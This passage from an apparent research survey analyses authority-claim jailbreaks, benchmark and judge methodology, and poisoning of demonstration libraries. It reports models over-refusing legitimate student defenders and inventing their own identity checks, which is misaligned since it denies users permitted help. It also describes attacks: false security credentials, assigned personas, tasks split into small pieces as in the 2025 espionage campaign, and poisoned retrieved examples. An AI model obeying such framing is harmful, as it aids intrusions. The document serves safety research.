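Experiments with factual questions show more directly that the degree of authority matters. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note in which a source endorsed a wrong answer. When the note called the source verified, seven of the models abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not become less accurate. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a verified source changed the most, although the effects of the wordings in between did not always increase with their strength. Every note for a given question named the same wrong answer, so the difference came from how authoritative the source sounded.

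Kumar and Chopra also compared a verified source with a user who claimed to be an expert. The source had the larger effect in most models. To find out whether the models process the two cues in the same way, the researchers calculated a direction for each cue from the average difference it made to the internal activity, much as Anil and colleagues had done for user and assistant roles. They then removed that direction while the model answered:

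*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

Here *h* is the activity, *v* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *h* · *v* is how far the activity extends along *v*. The subtraction removes the part of the activity along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows how much each removal changed Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
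|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant's persona | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Removing either direction mainly changed how the model responded to the cue the researchers had calculated it from. They found the same pattern in two other open models, but in a fourth, OLMo-2, they could not separate the source's effect from a change in the assistant's persona. A model can therefore learn to doubt users who claim expertise and still defer to a source, or the reverse. This is another reason not to apply the Wharton results to credential claims. However, the researchers tested the two directions on trivia questions, and the directions might behave differently when a model has to decide whether to refuse a harmful request.

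None of this shows that the effect comes from pretraining text. A model could also comply more often with a scientist because scientists are more likely to have a legitimate use for the information, which would be a judgement about risk rather than deference. The unity result counts somewhat against that explanation. A relative has no better reason than a stranger to want instructions for a controlled drug, yet changing the stranger to a relative had about twice the effect of changing the stranger to a scientist. To test the deference account, researchers could train small models on text that differs only in how often people obey experts, and measure whether an expert's request has more effect on the models trained on text with more obedience.

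## What happens when someone claims to be a security professional?

In the Wharton experiments, users never claimed a profession of their own, but real attackers do. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to break into organisations, partly by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Yet models refused students who really were defending networks more often when the students mentioned their authorisation.

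### The espionage campaign of 2025

In security work, the same action can be a crime or a paid service. Penetration testers break into a client's network with the client's permission to find its weaknesses before criminals do, and they use many of the same tools. The permission is usually in a contract that the model never receives.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, according to its full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to assign tasks to many copies of Claude and track the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90%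 of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it.

The operators first had to get past Claude's safety training, and Anthropic has given two accounts of how they did it. In the full report, Anthropic writes that they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms, which is a credential claim. In its shorter public summary, it writes that they told Claude it worked for such a firm, which is an assigned persona. They may have done both. The difference matters for defense because a model that has learned to doubt users' job titles may still accept a role that a user assigns to it.

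The operators also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. The copies of Claude that did these tasks could not see the whole operation, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Claude might have done many of them even if the operators had not claimed to be security professionals, since security staff ask for the same things every day. Anthropic's report doesn't compare the same tasks with and without the false claim, or count how often Claude refused, so we can't tell from it how much the claim contributed.

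Outside specialists also wanted more evidence. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could look for in their systems. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but wanted to know about the prompts, the failures and how often people had to intervene. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked for logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

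Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with organisations it has agreements with. He also said that people had built the software around Claude and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Most doubts concern how autonomous the attack was, not whether the operators lied to Claude. But outsiders cannot examine the conversations, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the role the false claim played.

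### Genuine defenders who mention their authorisation

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied honest users. Its 2,390 requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rates were 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

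The table shows how refusal rates varied with the wording. The attack terms are 11 words that defenders and attackers both use, such as "exploit" and "payload".

| Wording | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Attack terms | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Authorisation, in requests with attack terms | 50.0% | 28.7% |

These percentages imply that only around 130 requests mentioned authorisation and that models refused about 30 of them. The highest rate in the table, 50.0%, appears to come from only about ten requests.

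People may mention their authorisation mainly when they ask for something alarming, which would also explain why these requests are refused more often. To check this, Campbell and colleagues had the refused requests rewritten to remove the mention of authorisation but keep the technical purpose. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the wording itself caused some of the refusals.

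The claimed authorisation may not explain the whole drop in refusals. The researchers' description suggests that they sent only the refused requests again. If so, chance alone would have lowered the refusal rate, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Some refusals would have become answers anyway, and the requests already answered were not tested again. Sending the refused requests again unchanged would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance. Besides the authorisation, the one rewritten request in the paper changes the tool's purpose from training other people to improving the users' own skills.

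The labels were also crude. A program counted a request as mentioning authorisation if it contained terms such as "authorized" or "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise), but also if it contained "our network", which doesn't claim permission. The program identified refusals by set phrases, so it could count a full answer with a warning about misuse as a refusal. It labelled 50% of a sample of 200 answers as refusals, whereas the researchers who read them found that 35% were. If models add more warnings when users mention authorisation, this error would exaggerate the difference in refusal rates.

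Even taken at face value, the authorisation wording accounts for only about a tenth of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the classifier ranks every refused request above every answered one. A classifier using a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.83, but one using only the attack terms and authorisation wording scored 0.57. The models therefore seem to have reacted mostly to a request's overall resemblance to harmful ones. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak settings) and none of those about analysing logs.

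Campbell and colleagues suggest that mentioning authorisation might increase refusals because it signals that a request is sensitive, or because models have learned that jailbreaks often contain claims of authorisation. They also warn that an agent could face more refusals if its system message describes it as authorised to do security work. That is possible, but they did not test it, and models may give more weight to a system message than to a user's claim.

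The study included no malicious users, so it cannot show how often a false claim succeeds. Its results may also not hold for newer models. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across leading models.

### Checks that a model invents

A model that doubts a claim might try to verify it by questioning the user. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examined this with users who claimed to be one of the model's developers. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama all rejected the claim at first. But Qwen and Mistral, which the researchers used through their makers' websites, accepted it after a check they had invented themselves. So did a small Llama model running on the researchers' own computer. ChatGPT also invented a check, but maintained that the check could demonstrate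 only knowledge. Claude declined to invent one.

Harder questions would not fix such a check, because the model has no trusted record to compare the answers with, and people can answer correctly without being who they claim to be.

Accepting the identity did not appear to give the user any new powers. Llama continued to refuse requests for passwords and server details. For Qwen and Mistral, the only evidence is the models' own statements that their safety rules and the user's access had not changed. Abbas and Xu do not report sending these two models harmful requests before and after the check. They also don't say how many times they repeated the experiment, so the failure could be common or rare. A claim to be a developer may also work differently from a claim to be a security tester.

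The risk is greater when other software relies on the model's judgment. For example, an agent might save a note that a user is a verified developer and treat it as fact in a later session. *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, 2026) found that agents often deferred to a fabricated record of prior approval in a security vendor's single simulated scenario.

### How a claim can help attackers and hurt defenders

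These findings are compatible, partly because attackers can try again. If a claim of authorisation raised the chance of refusal to 50%, an attacker who tried ten wordings would still have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts were independent. A defender has less time to rephrase during an attack. Anthropic also investigated the campaign because it had progressed far, whereas Campbell and colleagues counted every request, including those that failed.

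The requests differed too. The espionage group gave Claude small tasks that looked routine, and the claim explained why the tasks belonged together. The students did not design their requests to get past a model's safety training, and some of the requests contained words that a model may associate with attacks.

A claim can also be evidence that a user is an attacker even when most people who make it are honest. In the competition, about 6% of genuine defenders used wording that counted as a mention of authorisation. Suppose that 30% of attackers use such wording and that attackers send 1% of all requests (both numbers are invented). In 10,000 requests, 30 would then come from attackers who mention authorisation and about 594 from defenders who do. The mention raises the probability that the user is an attacker from 1% to about 5%, which would give a model some reason to be more careful.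 But if it refused everyone who mentioned authorisation, about 95% of the people it refused would be honest.

A claim of authorisation could instead be reassuring if nearly all defenders made one and few attackers did. But that would not last, because false claims are easy to make and attackers would start making them as soon as it helped.

### Judging the request as if the claim may be false

One remedy is for the model to decide whether answering would be acceptable given everyone who might plausibly send the same request. Let *p* be the probability that the user is malicious, *b* the benefit of an answer to an honest user and *h* the harm if a malicious user gets it. Answering is worthwhile on average if:

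(1 − *p*) · *b* > *p* · *h*

When *p* is 1%, the model should answer unless the harm is at least 99 times the benefit. When *p* is 5%, the limit falls to 19 times. A claim that moves *p* from 1% to 5% changes the decision only for requests whose harm is between 19 and 99 times their benefit. At either value of *p*, the model should help someone read a log file and refuse to help them break into a named company's live system.

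This approach needs no proof of identity, and it gives attackers less to gain by lying. But it works poorly when an attacker splits an operation into small tasks, because *h* looks low for each one. The provider then has to look for patterns across many requests. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers' sustained activity eventually led to their detection, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic has since studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to look for high-risk behaviour as well as harmful content.

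This caution hurts honest users. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers can use models without safeguards. The espionage campaign complicates that argument. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for a Chinese state group to choose Claude when it could have used a private model, and suggested that the group wanted attention. The group may instead have found Claude useful enough to justify the risk of detection. If so, better safeguards on leading models would have made its work harder.

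### Published rules for unverified claims

Developers can also tell a model in advance how much weight to give a claim. Anthropic's constitution, for example, lets operators tell Claude to trust what users say about their occupation. That makes sense for a hospital or security firm that gives access only to its own staff.

However, an operator may be no easier to identify than a user. Anyone with an ordinary API account can write a system message, including one that describes every user as a licensed tester. The espionage group ran its own software around Claude, so it may have been able to put its cover story in the system message. Rules that give operators more weight therefore depend on how well the provider checks who its operators are.

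When a developer publishes its rules, honest users learn what information to provide, and outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with the developer's promises. But attackers also learn which claims are worth making. This matters less when a claim doesn't change what the model will do, as when it helps everyone with a low-risk task and nobody with a high-risk one.

Abbas and Xu propose a stricter approach, in which a separate login system supplies the user's role, who confirmed it and when the confirmation expires. The model could read this record but not change it, and other software would use it to decide which tools the user may control. The model should tell users that it cannot verify an identity, and should never describe a user as verified based on a conversation. This would prevent users from gaining permissions because the model invented an identity check. It would not settle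 whether the model should answer a risky question in an ordinary chat, so developers would still need to teach that judgement, perhaps with paired training examples that differ only in the user's claim about who they are.

### Identity checks outside the conversation

OpenAI and Anthropic now also check some users' identities themselves and relax their safeguards for those who pass. OpenAI introduced its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

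A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the answer to the same request depends on the user's access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write code demonstrating a published vulnerability and offered defensive help instead. With trusted access, it wrote the code but declined to use it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, wrote the code and used it against a live system. OpenAI chose these examples as illustrations, and they don't show how often each version refuses. By August, the company was offering approved defenders two tiers of access, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains.

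Anthropic has three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page that the company updated on 6 October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
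| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence besides identity | A description of the work | Proof of expertise, such as accreditation or certified testers | A detailed review in collaboration with the US government |

To be verified, individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent, so a user's unverified statement still counts when it is incriminating. This is reasonable because people have little to gain by falsely claiming to be criminals.

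An identity check shows who someone is, but not whether the owner of a network has agreed to an attack on it. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams (groups that attack systems to test them) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is a promise about future work, and the model cannot check whether the test in a given request was approved. Anthropic limits the risk by allowing an organisation to test only its own systems by default. Testing a customer's systems requires separate approval.

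Identity checks could also let a provider give less weight to claimed job titles in ordinary conversations, since genuine testers could get access another way. But this would probably not have stopped all of the 2025 campaign, because the operators disguised their attack as a series of routine security tasks, which ordinary models still help with. A state could also set up a front company and apply for access. Anthropic slows this down by requiring small testing firms without a recognised accreditation to have been registered for at least a year and to supply evidence of recent work.

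Neither company's announcements include refusal rates for verified users or the number who have misused their access. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for some permitted work.

### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Identity checks require people to hand over sensitive documents. Anthropic says Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the ID and selfie, while Anthropic decides how long to keep them. TechRadar reported that some users worried about how the companies would store and use this information. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that people could no longer use a chatbot under a pseudonym, and mentions concerns about an earlier exposure of ID images involving Persona.

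The conversations may be just as sensitive, because defenders discuss weaknesses that their organisations have not yet fixed. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. OpenAI may also restrict its most permissive models for customers who do not let it keep data. Deleting everything would better protect defenders' information, but it would make it harder for a provider to spot a verified user who is attacking someone.

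Some honest people will not qualify. Anthropic's programme is closed to free accounts, and its identity check rejects photocopies and digital IDs. Individuals cannot get more than Defense Access, however experienced they are. In an earlier October version of its page, Anthropic also said it considers the laws where an organisation operates, whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic could therefore refuse a competent defender because of their country or clients.

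OpenAI wrote in April that it does not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to rely on objective criteria and automated checks instead. These may make decisions more consistent, but OpenAI still chooses the criteria, and the checks still exclude defenders who lack the right documents.

Attackers can also take over an account that has already passed the checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys during break-ins. These keys let software use an AI account, and the criminals used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The report does not say that the account had special cyber access, but an account with it would be a more valuable target because its safeguards would already be looser.

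Both companies therefore require stronger protection for these accounts. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to turn on a login method that resists phishing (tricking people into revealing their login details). Organisations can instead confirm that they have an equivalent. Anthropic requires keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days and will stop allowing these keys on 15 December 2026. A seven-day limit would have shortened the three-week misuse of the stolen key, unless the criminals could create a new one. It would not help if they controlled an approved user's computer, because their requests would come through a genuine login.

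## How are these attacks tested, and what do the scores mean?

A provider that relaxes its safeguards for verified defenders, or tightens them for everyone else, needs to measure how the model's answers change. The usual measure is the attack success rate, but it also depends on the requests, the form of the attack, the number of attempts and the judge that scores the answers. For one set of 596 answers, the rate ranged from 3% to 53% depending on which of four judges was used.

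### Collections of requests

Most researchers start from a published collection.

| Collection | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful instructions | Testing whether a model refuses |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests in its test set, sorted by subject and type, with a trained judge | Comparing automated attacks and defences |
| JailbreakBench | A fixed set of harmful requests, with published attack prompts and shared settings | Repeating other researchers' attacks |
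| SG-Bench | 1,442 harmful requests on six kinds of safety problem | Testing whether refusals hold across tasks and styles of prompt |
| XSTest | 450 prompts | Testing over-refusal |

A list of requests such as AdvBench contains no attack. Researchers add the demonstrations or the claim of authority themselves, as Wei and colleagues did for their few-shot attacks. SG-Bench comes closer to testing demonstrations directly because it also varies the text around each request, using a role instruction, a task instruction or a few examples. Wang and colleagues report that the examples in those tests sometimes led models to give harmful answers.

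A test can include many jailbreaks and still leave out authority framing. Wang and colleagues used six jailbreaks, three of which give the model a persona, but none has the user claim a profession or cite an official's approval.

Over-refusal is also easy to measure badly. Wang and colleagues put XSTest's prompts inside their six jailbreaks, then subtracted each model's rate of unsafe answers from its refusal rate. Llama 2 refused 83.4% of the prompts and answered 4.3% unsafely, and they interpret the 79.1-point gap as significant over-refusal. But a model that refuses a jailbreak might still answer the same question from an honest user. The gap also widens when a model gives fewer unsafe answers, so this measure penalises safer models. A much better test is to send the harmless prompts without any attack, as Chen and colleagues did with SafeEnd.

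Two other collections, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, are still in use. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (October 2026) uses data from both to test automated judges. SORRY-Bench's creators control access to its data and release it in numbered versions.

The newest benchmark comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. Its trial version, 0.5, covered only single exchanges in English, and MLCommons warned that the judge made too many errors for high-stakes decisions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reported the first full results, from tests of eight open models on 264 requests in 11 categories of harm, such as violent crime and privacy violations.

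MLCommons keeps the individual attacks secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them uses harmful demonstrations or a false claim of authority. The researchers ran 12 attacks but left one out of the results because their judge could not score it properly. The omitted attack was in the Content Framing & Deception category, which sounds like the most likely to include false claims of authority.

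### From a request to a score

Wang and colleagues' test on AdvBench follows the usual procedure. They first sent the 520 requests unchanged to Pangu 7B, a small model from Huawei, which answered safely 99.8% of the time. They then rewrote every request with each of the six jailbreaks, which produced 3,120 attacked prompts. A second model, Qwen3Guard, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate against Pangu was 15.7%.

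The attacks behind that average differ widely in how often they succeed. Rewriting requests as poems succeeded 1.5% of the time, but an attack that pushes the model to begin its answer with agreement succeeded 36.9% of the time. An attacker who knew this would use only the more successful one. An attacker who tried all six on every request would succeed on at least 36.9% of requests, and on as many as 94.2% if no two attacks worked on the same request. The published averages do not show where the true figure lies in that range.

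Maple and colleagues also compare each request with and without an attack. They report the difference as the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

Across all eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 points under attack, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The average increase was about 21 points for the three models with 31 billion weights or fewer, which implies that it was close to zero for the five larger models. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one.

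The choice of requests also affects these figures. The researchers tried about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. They favoured those that most models handled safely, and two people then picked short, direct requests that would be easy to rewrite. The 11.08% therefore applies to requests on which models disagree. It would probably be lower for a random sample of harmful requests, because many of those would get no unsafe answers.

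The researchers also tuned the attacks on three models to find the most effective settings. One of these, Qwen2.5 7B, was among the eight models later tested, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated its gap.

### Yes-or-no scores, graded scores and probabilities

The crudest scoring method checks whether an answer begins with a stock refusal. It takes very little computation, but it counts evasive or irrelevant answers as successful attacks. A toxicity filter can miss an answer that describes a crime in polite language.

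HarmBench and JailbreakBench use judges that classify whether an answer fulfils the harmful request. HarmBench's judge is a version of Llama 2 trained for this purpose, whereas JailbreakBench gives written criteria to a general-purpose model. Either judge gives a vague paragraph and a complete set of instructions the same score if it labels both harmful.

StrongREJECT uses a graded score to account for "empty jailbreaks", which overcome a refusal but produce little of use. A refusal scores zero. For any other answer, the judge rates how specific and how convincing it is, and a formula converts the ratings to a score between 0 and 1. A newer method, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions, weights them, and scores how well the answer addresses each one.

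Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 answers are harmful and score 0.9 each, while the rest score zero. A new protection makes those 20 answers so vague that they score only 0.3 each. If researchers count every answer above 0.25 as harmful, the yes-or-no rate stays at 20%, although the average graded score falls from 0.18 to 0.06. But six complete answers that score 1 each and 94 refusals would also average 0.06, and that result would be more dangerous. Researchers who use graded scores should therefore publish the distribution of scores as well as the average.

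Maple and colleagues give each answer two grades from 0 to 2. The first measures how far the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the second measures how much it would help someone carry out the act. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it gets a low first grade and a high second grade. They then use rules for each category of harm to convert the grades into a yes-or-no verdict.

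Researchers can compute negative log-likelihood without a judge, and it can reveal an effect before the model's answers change. But they need access to the model's probabilities, and the measure covers only the wording they chose in advance. It is most useful for comparing prompts on the same model, such as one with 16 demonstrations and one with 32.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge flags 450 of the 500 harmful ones and 475 of the 9,500 safe ones. The measured success rate is therefore 9.25%, almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged answers are safe.

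In general:

measured rate = *p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

Here *p* is the true rate, *r* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. With the same judge, a model that never gave a harmful answer would score 5%, and one that gave them half the time would score 47.5%. The two kinds of error cancel out only when a third of the answers are harmful. This judge would therefore make both very good defences and very good attacks look worse than they are.

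*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers from HarmBench. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. The last column can be calculated from precision, recall and the number of harmful answers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
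|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's trained judge | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The human raters considered 45% of the answers harmful. The last three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not adjust the instructions to suit them, so better models or instructions would probably give more accurate judgments. Still, researchers who chose among these judges without checking their accuracy could report almost any result.

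Gao suggests multiplying a measured success rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms only if the precision comes from the same experiment, because precision falls as harmful answers become rarer. Gao's figures imply that HarmBench's judge wrongly flagged about 16% of safe answers. If only 5% of answers were harmful and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the measured success rate would be 20%. Multiplying by the published precision of 83.5% would lower that to 17%, still more than three times the true rate.

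Graded and structured methods seem to agree better with people. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six methods on two sets of answers that people had labelled, using the same model for the five methods that need one. JADES did best, with 92.3% accuracy on one set and 95.2% on the other, and StrongREJECT came second. JailbreakBench's method, which relies on a single overall verdict, reached 85.5% on the second set. That is not far above the 78% that a judge would have scored by calling every attack a failure, since only 73 of the 330 attacks in the set had succeeded.

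In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) got far worse results. The judges they tested did little better than chance on average on answers from four open models. Most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the answers. People labeled only those that StrongREJECT's trained scorer had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The researchers' counts imply that people considered only 22% of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, although the paper swaps this figure with the percentage considered not harmful.

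A judge can therefore be accurate overall but almost useless on the answers that are hard to classify. This matters most when nearly all attacks fail, because a few disputed answers then determine the success rate. Adding judges may not help, since Schwinn and colleagues found that several judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

Even human labels depend on what the labelers are asked to look for. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, whether or not its instructions would work. Maple and colleagues' second grade depends on whether the answer would help someone cause harm. A model that confidently gives useless instructions could fail the first test and pass the other.

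### Repeated attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

When *q* is 2%, at least one of fifty attempts succeeds about 64% of the time. Researchers may report either figure as the attack success rate, so the same model could have a rate of 2% or 64%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the first measure, the average over all attempts, from the second, the share of requests on which any of *N* attempts succeeds.

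However, an average success rate of 2% rises to 64% over fifty attempts only if every request is equally vulnerable. If a model always answered 2% of the requests and never answered the others, fifty attempts would still succeed on only 2% of the requests. Repeating the same attack should usually produce a figure between the two, but an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each safe one. After fifty attempts per request, the judge would have flagged at least one answer to 92% of the requests, and a researcher who counted any flag as a success would conclude that the model had almost no protection.

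Schwinn and colleagues found evidence of this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a request's characters and may try up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison it appeared to be the strongest attack, but had the lowest success rate after they corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first. Having a person read the flagged answers would be even more reliable, and is practical when there are only a few per request.

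### Leaked requests, familiar attacks and missing controls

AdvBench is public, so a developer may train a model on its requests, deliberately or because they appear in text collected from the web. The model could then refuse those requests without being better at recognising harmful requests in general. When Wang and colleagues sent the requests without an attack, Qwen 7B answered safely every time and DeepSeek 7B did so 54.8% of the time. We can't tell from these scores whether Qwen is more cautious in general or was trained on the requests. Rewording the requests without changing their meaning would help to distinguish the two.

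MLCommons keeps its attacked prompts private, but it took the original requests from a public practice set. A model that had trained on that set might refuse the original requests more often and still comply with the rewritten versions. Its Resilience Gap would be larger than that of a model that had not trained on them. Maple and colleagues plan to switch to a private set.

Developers can also train a model to recognise known jailbreaks, but it might then refuse any request that looks like one, even if the request is harmless. Maple and colleagues mention this as one possible reason some models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The models may also have misunderstood the rewritten requests, or the judge may have made errors. Putting harmless requests in the same jailbreaks would help test the first explanation. If a model refused those too, it would probably be reacting to the form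 of the prompt.

Keeping a benchmark's attacks secret makes them harder to train against, but it also makes the benchmark harder to check. MLCommons therefore lets authorised auditors and researchers examine the full evidence under controlled conditions.

Keeping an attack secret does not make it adaptive. HarmBench and AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, test single exchanges by design. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) argues that such tests understate the risk from attackers who keep adjusting their approach. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound. A single-turn test would have missed the largest effect in the Wharton team's 2026 study, which came from an earlier exchange.

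Many tests also lack matched controls. Researchers should compare harmful demonstrations with harmless ones of the same length. They should compare an authority claim with both the request alone and a matched prompt like the Wharton team's.

Wang and colleagues attribute the larger losses from examples of refusal partly to these examples being longer than the ordinary ones. But their experiment has no condition that keeps length constant, so it cannot support this explanation. In the two sample exchanges they print, the refusal is shorter, with 22 words against 25 for the ordinary one, though the other refusals may be longer.

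Finally, many results come from small or old models. Wang and colleagues tested models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and most of the answers in Mu's study came from models released in 2023 or earlier. The Wharton team found that newer models more often give partial answers, which a yes-or-no judge may score less accurately.

Researchers have practical reasons for using open models. Schwinn and colleagues left out commercial models because companies change them without notice, and because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Maple and colleagues were concerned that a provider might keep their secret prompts, and that its terms of service might forbid the test.

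### Tests of current commercial models

One recent outside test does cover leading commercial models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, ranks four of them by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines this as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Its researchers combined known jailbreak techniques automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts.

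For xAI's Grok 4.5, they estimated a cost of $58 for an attack that worked in every field they tested, and $24 for one that worked in cybersecurity alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was also less than $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same tools would cost more than $14,000.

Unlike an average success rate, a price takes repeated attempts into account. But the price depends on the attacker's tools, and FAR.AI says that a skilled person could probably find many more attacks. The cut-off is three quarters, so a jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests would not count. FAR.AI's announcement gives no separate results for harmful demonstrations or credential claims, so the ranking cannot show how well these four models resist either kind of attack.

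Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to FAR.AI, AI companies have described their safeguards in their own terms and usually compared a model only with its predecessor. Cisco recommends that organisations publish success rates for each family of attacks with every release. For many-shot attacks, readers would also need to know how many demonstrations the prompt contained, how long it was, and whether the demonstrations appeared under genuine role markers. For credential claims, they would need to know how the model responded to the same request without the claim, and how often it refused real professionals who made the claim truthfully. In both cases, they would need to know how many times the developer tried each request.

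## How do poisoned examples reach prompts, memories and training sets?

In most tests of harmful examples, the attacker puts them in their own prompt. But an attacker can also plant a poisoned example (a harmful or misleading one) in a library of demonstrations, an agent's memory or a training set, and an innocent user's request may then trigger the attack.

### Demonstration libraries

Some applications keep a library of sample requests with good answers. When a new request arrives, the software pastes a few of the most similar samples into the prompt as demonstrations. Safety Context Retrieval, the defence that looks up relevant refusals, works this way with a store of 50,000 examples.

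The staff and contractors who maintain a company's library of examples are best placed to poison it. Outsiders may also be able to do so if the company fills the library from public datasets or from past conversations that users rated highly.

When software selects examples by similarity, a few poisoned ones can reach many prompts. If it chose four examples at random from a set of 50,000 that included ten poisoned ones, only about 0.08% of prompts would contain a poisoned example. Because it chooses the closest matches instead, ten poisoned examples on one subject could appear in most prompts about that subject and almost nowhere else.

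A handful of harmful demonstrations had little effect on GPT-4's refusals in the early tests, so a poisoned library may harm honest users more than it helps someone seeking forbidden answers. Demonstrations usually appear as an assistant's replies, and a few pieces of bad advice in that format changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers on unrelated subjects. But the researchers wrote those prompts themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence about libraries in actual use.

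A poisoned demonstration remains a threat until someone deletes it. Deleting it protects new conversations immediately, because the model's weights have not changed. Users rarely see the demonstrations that the software fetched, so the operator has to notice the problem. This is much easier if the operator logs which demonstrations went into each prompt.

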